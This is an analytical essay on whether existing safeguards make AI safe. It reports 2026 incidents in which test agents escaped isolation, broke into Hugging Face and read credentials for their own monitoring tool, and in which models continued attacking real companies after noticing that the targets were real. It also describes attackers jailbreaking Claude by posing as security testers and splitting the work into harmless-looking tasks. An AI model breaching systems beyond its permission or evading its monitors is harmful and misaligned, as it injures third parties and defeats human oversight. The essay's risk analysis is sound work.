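The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Another internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and on 20 July it connected them to the break-in. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. By then nine days had passed since the intrusion began, and nearly eight weeks since agents had first reached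 the internet through the service.

A shared cause explains only part of this. The monitoring tools raised alerts, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. A better-designed network would have fixed the problem with the shared service but would not have changed the decision on 27 June to let the test continue.

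Even the monitoring was not fully separate from what it monitored. Less than three hours after the alert on 19 July, agents read a store of 956 passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool. If they had read the store before the alert, they might have been able to interfere with the tool.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, also examined the agents' behaviour. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore did not cover the warnings in May and June, and the main source on those is OpenAI's account of its own conduct. Brundage and colleagues had warned that year about developers setting the scope of outside assessments.

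### One testing firm and four developers

Irregular, a Tel Aviv startup, builds simulated computer networks in which developers can test their models' hacking ability. During such tests, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google gained access to real organisations' systems. The Record distinguishes these cases, in which Irregular had left an internet connection open by mistake, from the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed environment.

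The companies' own statements establish most of the link. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all blamed a misconfiguration involving Irregular. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, accepts in The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* that the firm made an error, though he says the models made matters worse by acting unexpectedly. Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) reports that Irregular says Google's case was the same issue.

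The phrase "one issue" also benefits Irregular because it makes several break-ins sound like a single mistake. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the firm's August account of what went wrong did not give the total number of incidents.

The main safeguard in these tests was supposed to be the lack of an internet connection. The model's own caution was a possible second safeguard, since a model might stop if it detected that it was attacking a real company. But Irregular typically told the models that they were in a safe testing environment and should do whatever was necessary to reach their goal. If the environment was not safe, Irregular's instructions gave the models a reason to ignore evidence that their targets were real.

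After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that models had compromised three organisations in six of them. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), which relays Anthropic's findings, says that in four of the six runs the model found evidence that its target was real and continued. In two of those four, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the test. The open connection and the model's misplaced confidence were different faults, but both came from the mistaken belief that nothing real was within reach.

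*Irregular Won't Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit* (Mercer, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its evaluations on 23 July and began telling the affected organisations on 27 July. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* reports that Meta learned of its case from Irregular. In OpenAI's case, a model had hacked a website that happened to have the same name as a fictional target. Irregular told all four developers in late July, but they informed the public separately, with Google last, about seven weeks after the first.

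These cases have a common cause, but the calculation about brakes does not apply directly to the four companies. A car crashes only if all its brakes fail, whereas a break-in by one company's model does harm even if the other three companies' tests go well. Suppose each developer used a different testing firm, and each firm had a 10% chance of making a serious error in a given year. The chance of at least one error would be 34%, but the chance that all four developers were affected would be only one in 10,000. If they all used the same firm, and an error there affected all of them, both chances would be 10%. Sharing a supplier can therefore make a year without incidents more likely, but when the supplier does make an error, it can affect all the developers at once.

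Sharing a supplier also makes it harder for developers and governments to check one another's conclusions. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in September that OpenAI had cited Irregular's evaluations in the safety documents for several models, and that Anthropic and the British government used a framework Irregular had designed. Treating the confidence of the two developers and the government as three separate opinions would therefore count some of the same work more than once. If the framework underestimated a danger, Anthropic and the government might both miss it. There is no sign that it does, since the error in 2026 concerned a network connection.

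### What the safeguards did prevent

The harm was limited. Hugging Face lost four private code repositories and some internal data, but a change the agents proposed to its code never reached a released product. Its systems also blocked an agent's requests for wider access. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

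Anthropic's six runs were about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed. That rate is low, but across so many runs it was enough to compromise three organisations.

Hugging Face's response is good evidence that independent safeguards are valuable. Hugging Face had a different owner from the test environment, and it had its own information and reasons to investigate. It found the intrusion and revoked stolen credentials before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But Hugging Face was also the victim, so it could respond only after the agents had reached it.

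OpenAI's products have more protection than the models in the test had. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the company found that adding the software and instructions it uses in products could cut attempts to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100. It also found that the second model, which reviews risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These are the company's own results, and it chose what to test after it knew what had gone wrong. The results still make it unlikely that an ordinary customer's agent would have behaved the same way.

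Anthropic and OpenAI both suspended evaluations. OpenAI also stopped training the model mainly responsible, removed the shared service from the test environment, and put two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk work. It expanded its monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and staff who receive a serious alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

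The 30-minute rule may matter more than the earlier alert, because staff had already received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. The two layers of isolation address the shared cause, since a flaw in one service should no longer defeat both layers. But OpenAI still runs all of these safeguards, so a single decision by the company could weaken several at once, as its decisions about the July test did.

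## What it shows that bad actors have been caught

People who think existing constraints are enough often point to the criminals and spies whom AI companies have stopped. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), between February 2024 and October 2025 the company disrupted and reported over 40 networks that broke its rules. These cases show that OpenAI looks for misuse and can find some of it, but not how much it missed.

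If a company catches *C* campaigns, and these are a share *d* of all campaigns, it misses *C*(1 − *d*)/*d*. A company that has caught 40 campaigns has missed 10 if it catches four in five, and 160 if it catches one in five.

A rising count is also ambiguous. Suppose the company catches 40 campaigns one year and 60 the next. If it detected 80% of campaigns in both years, attempts rose from 50 to 75 and the number missed from 10 to 15. But if there were 100 attempts in both years and detection improved from 40% to 60%, the number missed fell from 60 to 40.

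Screeners at American airports found 2,653 guns in carry-on bags in 2015, 20% more than the year before. HeraldNet's *TSA finds more guns in carry-on bags in 2015* (2016) reports that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, suggested its staff had become better at searching. More people were also flying, which may have contributed.

### What AI developers publish about misuse

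Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from hacking and fraud to biological misuse. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they "aren't typical misuse", so they are a poor guide to how common or harmful misuse is in general, and could lead readers to overestimate or underestimate it.

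In a separate analysis, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That number can't be compared with OpenAI's 40 networks, because one group may use many accounts.

Anthropic finds cases of misuse through its own detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence*. Its best-known case is an espionage campaign that it detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Claude, Anthropic's AI model, carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack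 into small technical tasks that each looked harmless.

The attack went on long enough to trigger detection. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. The bans may not have ended the intrusions, because Anthropic found signs that the attackers had given other teams lasting access.

Considerable harm also came before the bans in several of the 2026 cases. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Another member broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Anthropic accurately says that it disrupted all of these operations,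 but readers could wrongly take this to mean that it prevented the thefts.

Other campaigns achieved very little. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to write social media posts about data centres, tariffs and other subjects. Most of the posts that OpenAI found drew little or no response.

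Neither of the reports on espionage and influence operations estimates how many similar campaigns the company missed, and Anthropic's 2026 account of hacking cases doesn't appear to either. The number would be hard to estimate, partly because each company sees only what happens on its own systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. OpenAI has also described a Chinese strategy that emphasises open-weight models on local machines, where no developer can monitor their use.

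Attackers also hide among honest customers. One politically motivated hacker spent a month using only stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use an AI model, so his activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. Banned groups can also return. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an influence operation, probably Russian, had done so.

Developers are more likely to learn of the largest harms. An airline that loses millions of passenger records, for example, will probably notice eventually, even if nobody traces the theft to an AI model.

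A developer could estimate how many campaigns it misses by comparing the results of two independent ways of finding them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose the developer's automated tools find 40 campaigns, outside partners find 20, and ten are on both lists. The tools found half of the partners' campaigns, so they probably find about half of all campaigns, which would make the total about 80. Together, the tools and partners found 50, so they missed about 30. The estimate will be too low if the tools and partners tend to find the same easy cases.

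### Terrorist plots

Researchers who study terrorism have a better idea of what was missed than those who study AI misuse, because bombings and shootings rarely go unnoticed. The book *Countering Terrorism* points out that the public mostly sees the attacks that happened, not the attempts that were stopped. Most of what the public knows about AI misuse, by contrast, comes from developers' reports about the cases they caught.

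Martha Crenshaw, Erik Dahl and Margaret Wilson collected both kinds of case in *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), published by START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland. They found 121 plots between 1993 and 2017. They counted a plot as failed if the plotters made a mistake or changed their minds, and as foiled if somebody else intervened. A plot was completed if the plotters carried it through to the last stage, and successful if the planned violence took place, however many people it killed. One plot could have several of these labels.

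Eighty-two percent of the plots were at least partly foiled. Fifteen succeeded completely and another ten partly succeeded, so about one in five achieved at least part of its aim.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, treats a count of foiled plots as a "successful track record" in *39 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11*. The count excludes plots that succeeded, so it would be 39 whether two others had succeeded or 50.

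Some kinds of attacker in the START data succeeded far more often than others. Among people who acted, or possibly acted, without outside guidance or face-to-face contact with other plotters, 63% had some success. Surveillance and informants were the main reason about two-thirds of the foiled plots failed, and both work less well against someone who talks to nobody.

Anthropic reports that individual hackers now use AI to run campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. An attacker who needs no accomplices has fewer people who might report him. However, he has to describe at least part of his plan to an AI model, and the developer may be monitoring its use. He can avoid that risk by running an open-weight model on his own computer.

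Even these data do not give an accurate count of attempts. Of the 42 plots that reached the final stage, the authorities had known about 12 since the plotters first expressed their intent. Most of those 12 involved undercover officers who supplied fake weapons. Some of the plotters might never have obtained a real bomb, in which case their arrest prevented less than it seemed to. In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) notes that organisations that study terrorism prosecutions think the government has exaggerated how many plots it foiled. The data may also leave out plots known only to intelligence agencies, because START relied on public sources, and nobody can count the people who planned an attack and quietly gave up.

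### Covert tests of airport screening

Covert tests avoid most of this difficulty because the testers know how many attempts they made. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* that investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 tests. One investigator set off an alarm, and the screener who then patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. Screeners with a detection rate above about 12% would be unlikely to miss 67 times in 70 tests.

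Screeners also found a record 2,653 guns that year. If they had detected real guns at the same rate as the test items, they would have missed about 59,000 others. They presumably missed far fewer, because a gun that a traveller has left in a bag should be easier to find than something a tester has hidden. But the record was not evidence that screeners would find a carefully hidden bomb.

In 2013 John Pistole, then head of the TSA, responded to such results by calling the testers "super terrorists" because they knew exactly what the screeners' procedures were. If so, real attackers would do worse. But John Roth, the inspector general whose office ran the 2015 tests, told Congress that his testers were auditors "without any special knowledge or training". Roth (2015) explained in *TSA* that he could not confirm the figure of 67 in public because the exact results were classified. He called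 the results "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent across all eight airports.

Screeners may have improved somewhat afterwards. Kerley and Cook (2017) reported in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* that screeners, their equipment or their procedures had failed more than half of a later set of tests. When they asked a source whether the failure rate was 80%, the source said they were "in the ballpark". Testing improves security only if somebody acts on the results. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in 2019 that the TSA had set no timetable for fixing the weaknesses its own tests uncovered.

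### Years without a disaster

A safeguard can be weak even if a long time passes without a disaster. The 2015 tests suggest that airport screeners would have missed most well-hidden bombs, yet no terrorist had brought down an American airliner since the attacks of September 2001. That may be partly because few people tried. Intelligence agencies also stopped some who did, including the group that planned in 2006 to blow up transatlantic flights with liquid explosives.

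Statisticians can calculate how much a clean record shows by itself. If the yearly risk is *p*, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of *n* years without an event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest risk compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 30 event-free years, this gives a yearly risk of 9.5%. A useful shortcut, dividing three by the number of trials, gives 10%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

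The 10% yearly risk is an upper limit, so the real risk may be far lower. But 30 years without an event would not be surprising even if the risk were substantial. At a 2% yearly risk, the chance of that is about 55%. Lowering the upper limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 event-free years.

AI has a much shorter record. Chatbots like ChatGPT have been in wide use for about four years, and four event-free years are compatible with a yearly risk of up to 53%. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, but anyone who rejects that figure has to rely on something other than the record.

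Changing conditions make the record even weaker evidence. The calculation treats every year as another trial of the same thing. But a surgeon who has removed 30 appendixes without a death has shown very little about how her first heart transplant will go. Similarly, a year in which AI models could not plan a serious attack is little evidence about a year in which they can.

A clean record is therefore most useful in combination with other evidence. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against relying on the upper limit alone, because a deliberately cautious figure can lead to bad decisions later. It recommends starting from everything already known about the risk. Starting from supposed ignorance is not neutral, since one standard way of doing so gives an estimated yearly risk of 3.1% after 30 event-free years and another gives 1.6%.

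Suppose engineers' existing evidence about a dam is equivalent to having seen one failure in 1,000 years. After 30 more years without a failure, their estimate of the yearly chance of failure falls only to one in 1,030. They have good reason to feel safe, but nearly all of it comes from what they knew before those 30 years. Someone who thinks AI is safe may have similar reasons, such as the physical difficulty of making a biological weapon, but then their argument depends much more on those reasons than on the years without a disaster.

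### Near misses

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, define a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but, by luck, didn't. In their experiments, people made decisions about hazards such as a hurricane or a storm approaching an oil rig. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that didn't happen underestimated the danger and took more risk. But a near miss can prompt people to act if they see it as a disaster that almost happened.

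The same event can therefore make people more careful or less, depending on how they interpret it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) had earlier argued in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that managers tend to count near misses as successes and so feel safer, even when the statistical risk has not changed. These experiments concern how people react, so they can't settle whether a particular near miss was good or bad news, which depends on why the disaster didn't happen. If two aircraft avoid a collision because a controller saw the danger and warned the pilots, the safeguard worked and will probably work again, but if they avoid it because one happened to take off a minute late, the passengers were only lucky.

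Both a safeguard and an accidental weakness of the model hindered the espionage campaign of 2025. Anthropic noticed the attack and banned the accounts, though rather late. Claude also exaggerated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check everything. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks, but developers are trying to remove it because it also annoys honest customers. The small number of successful break-ins therefore doesn't prove safety, since there might have been more with a more reliable model.

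OpenAI's staff faced a similar choice over the June alert that preceded the Hugging Face break-in, and they let the test continue.

### When catches are reassuring

With card fraud, catches can justify confidence. Customers report many of the fraudulent payments that a bank fails to block, so the bank can estimate its detection rate. It can also limit the loss on any one card. If it has blocked 95% of fraud by value for several years and criminals have not changed their methods, it can reasonably expect similar losses next year.

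AI developers usually lack the customers' complaints, but they could copy the airport tests. Suppose outside testers secretly run 100 simulated misuse campaigns on a company's systems and the company detects 80. Its detection rate for campaigns like those would be about 80%, so 40 real catches would suggest about ten misses. The testers would have to keep changing their methods as criminals changed theirs. They would also need the independence that outside auditors of AI often lack. Roth told Congress that it is "an inherent conflict of interest" if the organisation under audit decides what its auditors may see.

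A good detection rate is enough only if the missed cases are tolerable, and they aren't if one of them could start a pandemic. We can't learn from even 1,000 successful frauds how well people would contain a much larger kind of harm. So before relying on a record of catches, it is worth comparing the worst harm people have already handled with the worst the next attempt could plausibly do.

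## Whether relying on others weakens the constraint

A safeguard that depends on human effort may weaken when people rely on it, because those who run it may try less hard if they think someone else will catch what they miss. In that case *e*, the share of the danger that constraints remove, falls partly because people believe it is high. A sea wall doesn't have this problem, since it holds back the same amount of water however many people rely on it. Reliance can also spoil the evidence, since widespread calm is a poor sign of safety if people are calm because others are.

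### The smoke experiment

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that soon began to fill with smoke. According to Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but only three of the eight groups of three students did, even though the smoke became thick enough to make people cough. Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care reported it only 10% of the time.

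If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and ignored one another, at least one would report it 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). Eight groups is a small sample, but if each group were only as likely as a lone student to report the smoke, there would be less than a 3% chance of so few reports.

One explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less obliged to act when others could act instead. *Bystander Apathy* describes everyone hoping that someone else will step up first. Another explanation is what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Nobody is sure whether there is an emergency, so each student tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and sees only other people trying to look calm. The experiment cannot fully separate these explanations, because the two actors pretended to be calm and could also have gone for help.

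Pluralistic ignorance is the greater problem for the evidential reading, which takes other people's inaction as a sign that a danger isn't real. Suppose an observer thinks a danger has a 50% chance of being real, and that an expert who investigates will warn of half of all real dangers and no false ones. If three experts investigate separately and all stay silent, the probability falls to 11%. If one investigates and stays silent, and the other two copy her, it falls only to 33%. An observer who sees only that all three are silent can't tell which case applies.

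### Why AI may have no fire alarm

Yudkowsky thinks people hesitate over smoke mainly because they fear looking foolish. Smoke under a door is a better sign of fire than an alarm is, so if people hesitated because they doubted there was a fire, they should hesitate even more over an alarm. Yet people leave readily when an alarm rings. Everyone knows that the others have heard it too, so nobody will look silly for walking out.

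A reader of the essay suggested a simpler reason, which is that schools drill children to leave when they hear the bell. Both explanations could be true, but the reader's is more hopeful because people can also rehearse responses to other signals. For example, an AI company could decide in advance what it will do if a model passes a particular test.

Yudkowsky borrows a comparison from Stuart Russell to answer people who wanted to postpone safety work until AGI was clearly near. If astronomers spotted a spaceship due to land in thirty years, nobody would wait for it to come closer before starting to think about it. Anyone who did want to wait should at least have a schedule of what to do and when.

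He also doubts that a clear signal will come, because people can explain away any particular achievement. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, it mostly showed that a machine could play chess without much general ability. AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, impressed him more, but he did not claim to know whether it meant AGI was ten years away. Even inventors have misjudged their own work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, but they flew two years later.

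Some of his evidence about AI experts is weaker. He describes a conference panel that mostly agreed AGI was very far away. When he asked the panelists for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years, only two answered, after a silence. He took this as a sign that they had been saying what was respectable without having a forecast in mind. He also cites a survey of 352 researchers by Grace and others. Those asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance within 44 years, while those asked about automating every occupation gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Another reader pointed out that the occupation group had first answered questions about several particular jobs, which may have pushed their final answer later.

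Events since 2017 partly support Yudkowsky. He wrote that some scientists would believe in AGI only when an AI system seemed clever in conversation. Chatbots now do, and experts still disagree about how near AGI is. But fear of looking foolish has restrained people less than he expected. Leading scientists publicly named extinction as a risk in 2023, and the heads of several AI companies have since talked openly about slowing down. Anyone who infers safety from other people's calm now has to explain why so many informed people are worried.

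### The volunteer's dilemma

People may do nothing even if they all see the danger and nobody minds looking foolish, because each would rather someone else took on the burden. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson claimed that the larger a group is, the less likely it is to provide even a minimal amount of something that benefits all its members. *Let George Do It* quotes this claim and describes the volunteer's dilemma, a game that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann devised in 1985 to capture the problem.

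In the game, *n* people each decide whether to act, without knowing what the others will do. If at least one acts, everyone gains *b*. Each person who acts loses *c*, which is less than *b*. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) derives what happens if everyone is self-interested and acts with the same probability *p*.

A person who acts is certain to end up with *b* − *c*. A person who does nothing gets *b* unless all the other *n* − 1 people also do nothing, which has probability (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). In equilibrium these choices must be equally good, since otherwise everybody would switch to the better one. So

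*b* − *c* = *b*[1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1)]

which simplifies to (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*. Each person therefore does nothing with probability (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)), and the chance that all *n* of them do nothing is

(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1))

If acting costs a fifth of what each person gains, the results are:

| People in the group | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
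| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 19.7% |

A person on her own would always act, because she would gain more than she lost. In a group of any size, the chance that none of the others acts is 20%, because that is the chance at which each person is indifferent between acting and waiting. In a pair, each person is still 80% likely to act, so both rarely wait. In a group of 100, each person is so unlikely to act that counting her along with the others barely lowers the 20% chance that nobody does.

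The game also has equilibria in which one particular person acts and the rest rely on her. Relying on others is then harmless, as at a swimming pool with a lifeguard on duty. It becomes dangerous when people know that somebody should act but don't know who.

### What people do when they play the game

In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) tested the theory with groups of two to 12 people. As predicted, people volunteered less often in larger groups. But cases in which nobody volunteered became rarer as the groups grew, whereas under the theory they should become more common.

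*Application*, a reanalysis of their data, fits a model in which people's choices are partly random. The model puts the volunteering rate at 67% in pairs and 20% in groups of 12, so nobody would volunteer about 11% of the time in pairs and 7% of the time in the larger groups. With the same payoffs but perfectly calculating players, the equilibrium rates of nobody volunteering are 6% and 22%. A little randomness makes large groups safer because one person who volunteers when calculation favors waiting is enough.

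Kopányi-Peuker ran a larger experiment in which 648 people played once for real money, in groups of three to about 100. A volunteer secured €10 for every member of the group and paid either €5 or €8. Every group of 15 or more had a volunteer. In the group of 103, where volunteering cost €5, about 22 people volunteered, although one would have been enough. Only one group of about 100 played at each price, but under the theory each had at most an even chance of having any volunteer.

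Groups of three did much worse. Two-thirds had a volunteer when volunteering cost €5, and only 41% did when it cost €8. The companies building the most capable AI systems are more like these small groups than a crowd, since there are few of them and each would give up a great deal by holding back.

Kopányi-Peuker also describes an experiment by Babcock and others in which groups of three had two minutes for somebody to volunteer. About 84% of the groups succeeded, but in two-thirds of those cases the volunteer acted at the last moment. Those players could see how much time they had left. If Yudkowsky is right that AI will give no clear signal, developers who wait for the last moment may not recognise it.

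### Fights on street cameras

Research on bystanders began largely because of the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. Newspapers reported that 38 people had watched and done nothing, but later researchers found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses.

Real bystanders often do help. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues examined surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and the English city of Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious violence. In 91% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help a victim. On average there were 16 bystanders, and nearly four of them stepped in. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by about 10%.

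The figure depends partly on what counts as help. PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10* notes that the definition included small gestures such as a calming touch. The cameras were also in areas with many bars and nightclubs, where drink may have made people bolder. Bystanders were not randomly assigned to fights, so the footage cannot prove that a larger crowd caused more help.

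Even so, the study is strong evidence against the idea that people in a crowd usually leave everything to one another. The smoke experiment may have turned out differently because smoke under a door is ambiguous and a fight usually isn't. AI presents both kinds of danger. A company knows something is wrong when an AI agent breaks into its systems, but a gradual loss of human control would be more ambiguous, like the smoke.

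### Two people checking the same machine

Many safeguards depend on people watching for faults that rarely occur. Employers sometimes assign two people to the same check, but Sagan warned that guards become less careful when others are also on duty, and the same may be true of people who share a check.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. Part of the job was to check an automatic system's decisions against the raw data. People who worked alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 decisions, while those who believed that a partner was checking the same decisions checked 85. Together, the two partners covered 125.

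If each partner had worked as hard as people did alone, and had chosen independently which decisions to check, a pair would have covered about 137. By that estimate, reduced effort removed about half the benefit of a second person. Cymek and colleagues conclude that it can cancel the whole benefit, because the difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant. But an experiment with 36 people could easily miss a modest benefit.

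*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), which reports two later experiments, gives better evidence for their conclusion. People with a partner found 25% fewer of the automatic system's failures than people working alone, and pairs together did no better than one person. But when people expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as carefully as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person.

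A second checker's effort can also depend on whether they can see what the first has done. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked pairs of people to search the same images, one after the other, for rare targets. The task was designed to resemble looking for tumours in breast scans. The second inspector spent less time searching when the first one's marks were visible, but showed no sign of slackening when they were hidden. In both experiments, pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

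If two checkers miss faults independently, each has to become much less careful before the pair does worse than one careful person working alone. If that person misses 10% of faults, the pair does worse only when each checker misses more than about 32%, since 0.32² is about 10%. If the two tend to miss the same faults, a smaller drop in care is enough. In the worst case, they miss exactly the same faults, and any drop in care makes the pair worse than one careful person.

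### Promises that depend on rivals

The volunteer's dilemma fits some safety work well. If one company finds a reliable way to detect deception in AI models and publishes it, every other company can use it. A pause in development is different because one company's pause does not stop the others. Suppose a pause is useful only if four developers all join, and each is independently 80% likely to do so. All four will then join only 41% of the time, so each developer has good reason to pause only if its rivals do.

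In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models, to let it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

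This makes some sense for misuse, because OpenAI's refusal to help a criminal prevents less harm if the criminal can get the same help elsewhere. It makes less sense for misalignment, because a rival's badly controlled system does not make OpenAI's any safer, and a second badly controlled system would add to the danger.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company far ahead can stop for a while without being overtaken. But if two developers are level and both follow this rule, neither has to pause, however dangerous their systems are.

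Anyone reassured by Anthropic's pledge in 2025 was relying on a constraint that Anthropic could remove by itself. People who rely on OpenAI's safeguards have a similar problem, because under OpenAI's clause a third company's decision could weaken those safeguards.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers paused some of their work in 2026 without waiting for their rivals. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Zuckerberg said Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

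These decisions delayed the companies in a close race, which counts against the view that no developer will act alone. They are weaker evidence that a developer would stop because of a danger it had only predicted, because OpenAI and Anthropic paused after their models had broken into other organisations, when continuing could have been expensive. Some of the pauses were also short. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra six days after it ended the hold on its largest training run.

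On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower and more coordinated approach in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of its progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, which it could do without anyone else's agreement. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic's action therefore led OpenAI to promise more, the opposite of what happened to the partners in the chemical plant.

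Amodei's other proposals, which require rivals and governments to act too, met more resistance. Three days later Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed to Meta's own delay. Trump said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes".

### The White House accord

Developers and the US government have also looked to each other to keep AI safe. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on AI safety, Reuters reported. On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which he described as a way for the firms to "self-police", according to the Associated Press. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it, although Trump called it morally binding.

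The accord could still help by making clear who should act. An auditor whose job is to look for a particular danger, like the lifeguard, has less excuse to leave it to somebody else. A company that signs in public may also be embarrassed to withdraw. But a developer that expects its competitors to ignore the accord has the same reason to ignore it as before it signed.

If the companies keep to the accord, several groups will check some of the same models. A developer's staff will test them, the auditor and the board committee will review that work, and US intelligence agencies will screen models before release under the separate voluntary scheme that TVW described. Cymek's experiments suggest that these groups would work harder if each had to answer for the dangers it missed. It would also help if the auditor tested a model before seeing the developer's results. Like the second inspector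 who could see the first one's marks, an auditor who starts from the developer's report may stop searching too soon.

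## When the argument has force

The argument from existing constraints is strongest as advice about where to put the next hour or dollar. Someone with one free evening a week can't work on every danger, and she will often do more good on a problem hardly anyone has noticed than on one that already occupies thousands of capable people. She can believe this and still think the crowded problem is more dangerous.

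### What one more dollar adds

People who work on a problem tend to start with the easiest parts. Suppose a field of research contains ten problems that each take a day to solve, ten that take ten days and ten that take 100 days. Suppose also that the hard problems are on average no more valuable than the easy ones. The first ten problems take ten days in total, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. Solving each batch does about as much good as solving the one before but takes ten times as long.

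The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, calls this pattern the "law of logarithmic returns". If *R* is the total effort that everyone has put into a field, the benefit *B* is roughly

*B* = *k* ln *R* + *c*

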